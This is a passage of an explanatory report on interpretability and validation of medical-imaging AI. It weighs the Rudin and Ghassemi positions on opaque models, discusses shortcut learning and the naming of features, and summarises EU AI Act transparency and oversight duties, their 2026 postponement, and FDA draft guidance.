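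In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson accept opaque models in high-stakes decisions only when "absolutely necessary", and they doubt that such models ever are. They recommend always aiming for an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a different conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They agree that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but recommend rigorous validation on varied groups of patients. A heatmap may highlight the right part of a lung without revealing what the model used there. Doctors tend to assume that the model used what they would have looked for, so the explanation can increase their trust in a wrong prediction. Doctors already use treatments whose mechanisms are only partly understood, such as paracetamol, because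 trials support them.

The argument from drug trials is weaker for software that can rely on a shortcut. Validation finds a shortcut only if the test data include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, PubMedCLIP's classifier made no mistakes on the NIH test scans, and the shortcut became apparent only on scans from other sources. This supports Rudin's view that people should be able to examine how a model reaches its answer.

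Ghassemi and colleagues could reply that this calls for more varied test data. They accept explanations as a way for developers and auditors to look for faults across many cases, but they object to using them as reassurance about a single patient. They also do not think that simple models solve the problem, because a transparent model can still depend on an unrecognised confounder, and too much detail can make its mistakes harder for people to notice.

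A model that applies a linear head to named features is interpretable only in its last step, although it resembles the kind of model Rudin recommends. A deep network still computes the features, and someone names them after training. A feature named "lung edge" might also respond to skin folds, which can look similar on an X-ray. Like a heatmap, the name can therefore misrepresent what the network computes. Intervention tests can reduce this uncertainty for a set of scans, but they cannot guarantee that the name fits the next patient.

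Requiring every feature to be readable would be hard to justify at present, because most features of current encoders have no reliable name and the readable output of a non-negative encoder can be much less accurate on new kinds of images. Validation at new hospitals should be the minimum requirement. Readable features can still suggest which groups of patients to test. If nobody had recorded which patients had a drain, a drain feature might be the first sign that the hospital needed to compare patients with and without one.

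### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Three articles of the Act, in the text adopted in 2024, matter most here:

- **Article 13, transparency.** Hospitals and other users must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. They must cover its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".
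- **Article 14, human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- **Article 15, accuracy and robustness.** The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it.

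None of these articles requires readable internal features. A provider could probably meet Article 13 with clear instructions, meaningful scores and well-documented limitations, even if nobody could say what any dimension of the embedding means. The Act requires technical documentation to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and any pre-trained components, but not the meaning of each dimension.

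These duties don't apply yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include emergency patient triage, so the developer of a tool like the one in the example should check whether the earlier date applies.

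A system on the market before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. Replacing the encoder could plausibly count as a significant change.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the high-risk requirements excessive and argues that the amendment mainly provided extra time. The duties for medical devices may still become narrower. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a provisional agreement, reached in May, to limit AI Act requirements where medical device law already imposes similar ones, leaving the details to later implementing acts.

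### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, the most relevant document is the FDA's draft guidance from January 2025, which is not binding and has not been finalized. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalizing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

The FDA recommends that developers generally test a device at sites that supplied no development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, site and scanner type. It doesn't expect every group to be large enough for a firm conclusion unless the developer makes a specific claim about that group. The invented reviewer's rule for emphysema is therefore stricter than the FDA's draft.

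For a shared encoder, the draft's most useful recommendation is that developers identify the pre-training dataset and explain how they obtained the pre-trained model. They should also describe the model, including its "features", in enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. The draft does not say that a person must be able to name these features, and it acknowledges that a full explanation of a deep network's recommendations may not be feasible.

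The draft also warns that poorly designed explanations can significantly mislead users, and recommends testing explanations with their intended users. If a hospital's screen displayed "lung edge" beside each flag, the developer would need to test whether the label made radiologists more likely to catch wrong flags or to accept them.

One US legal criterion comes closer to requiring an explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from device regulation if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so readable features would not exempt an X-ray tool.

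The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how developers can also ask the agency to authorise planned changes in advance. A developer who plans to retrain an encoder should include new naming and intervention tests in the plan, because the old feature names may no longer apply.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how errors are difficult to trace when a device uses another company's foundation model and little is known about that model's training data or design. A classifier that only flags X-rays can have the same problem, although it isn't generative. The FDA paper proposes benchmark tests of a device's clinical knowledge and safety, followed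 by evidence from real or realistic clinical use. Both steps test what the device does, and the paper doesn't commit the FDA to adopting them.
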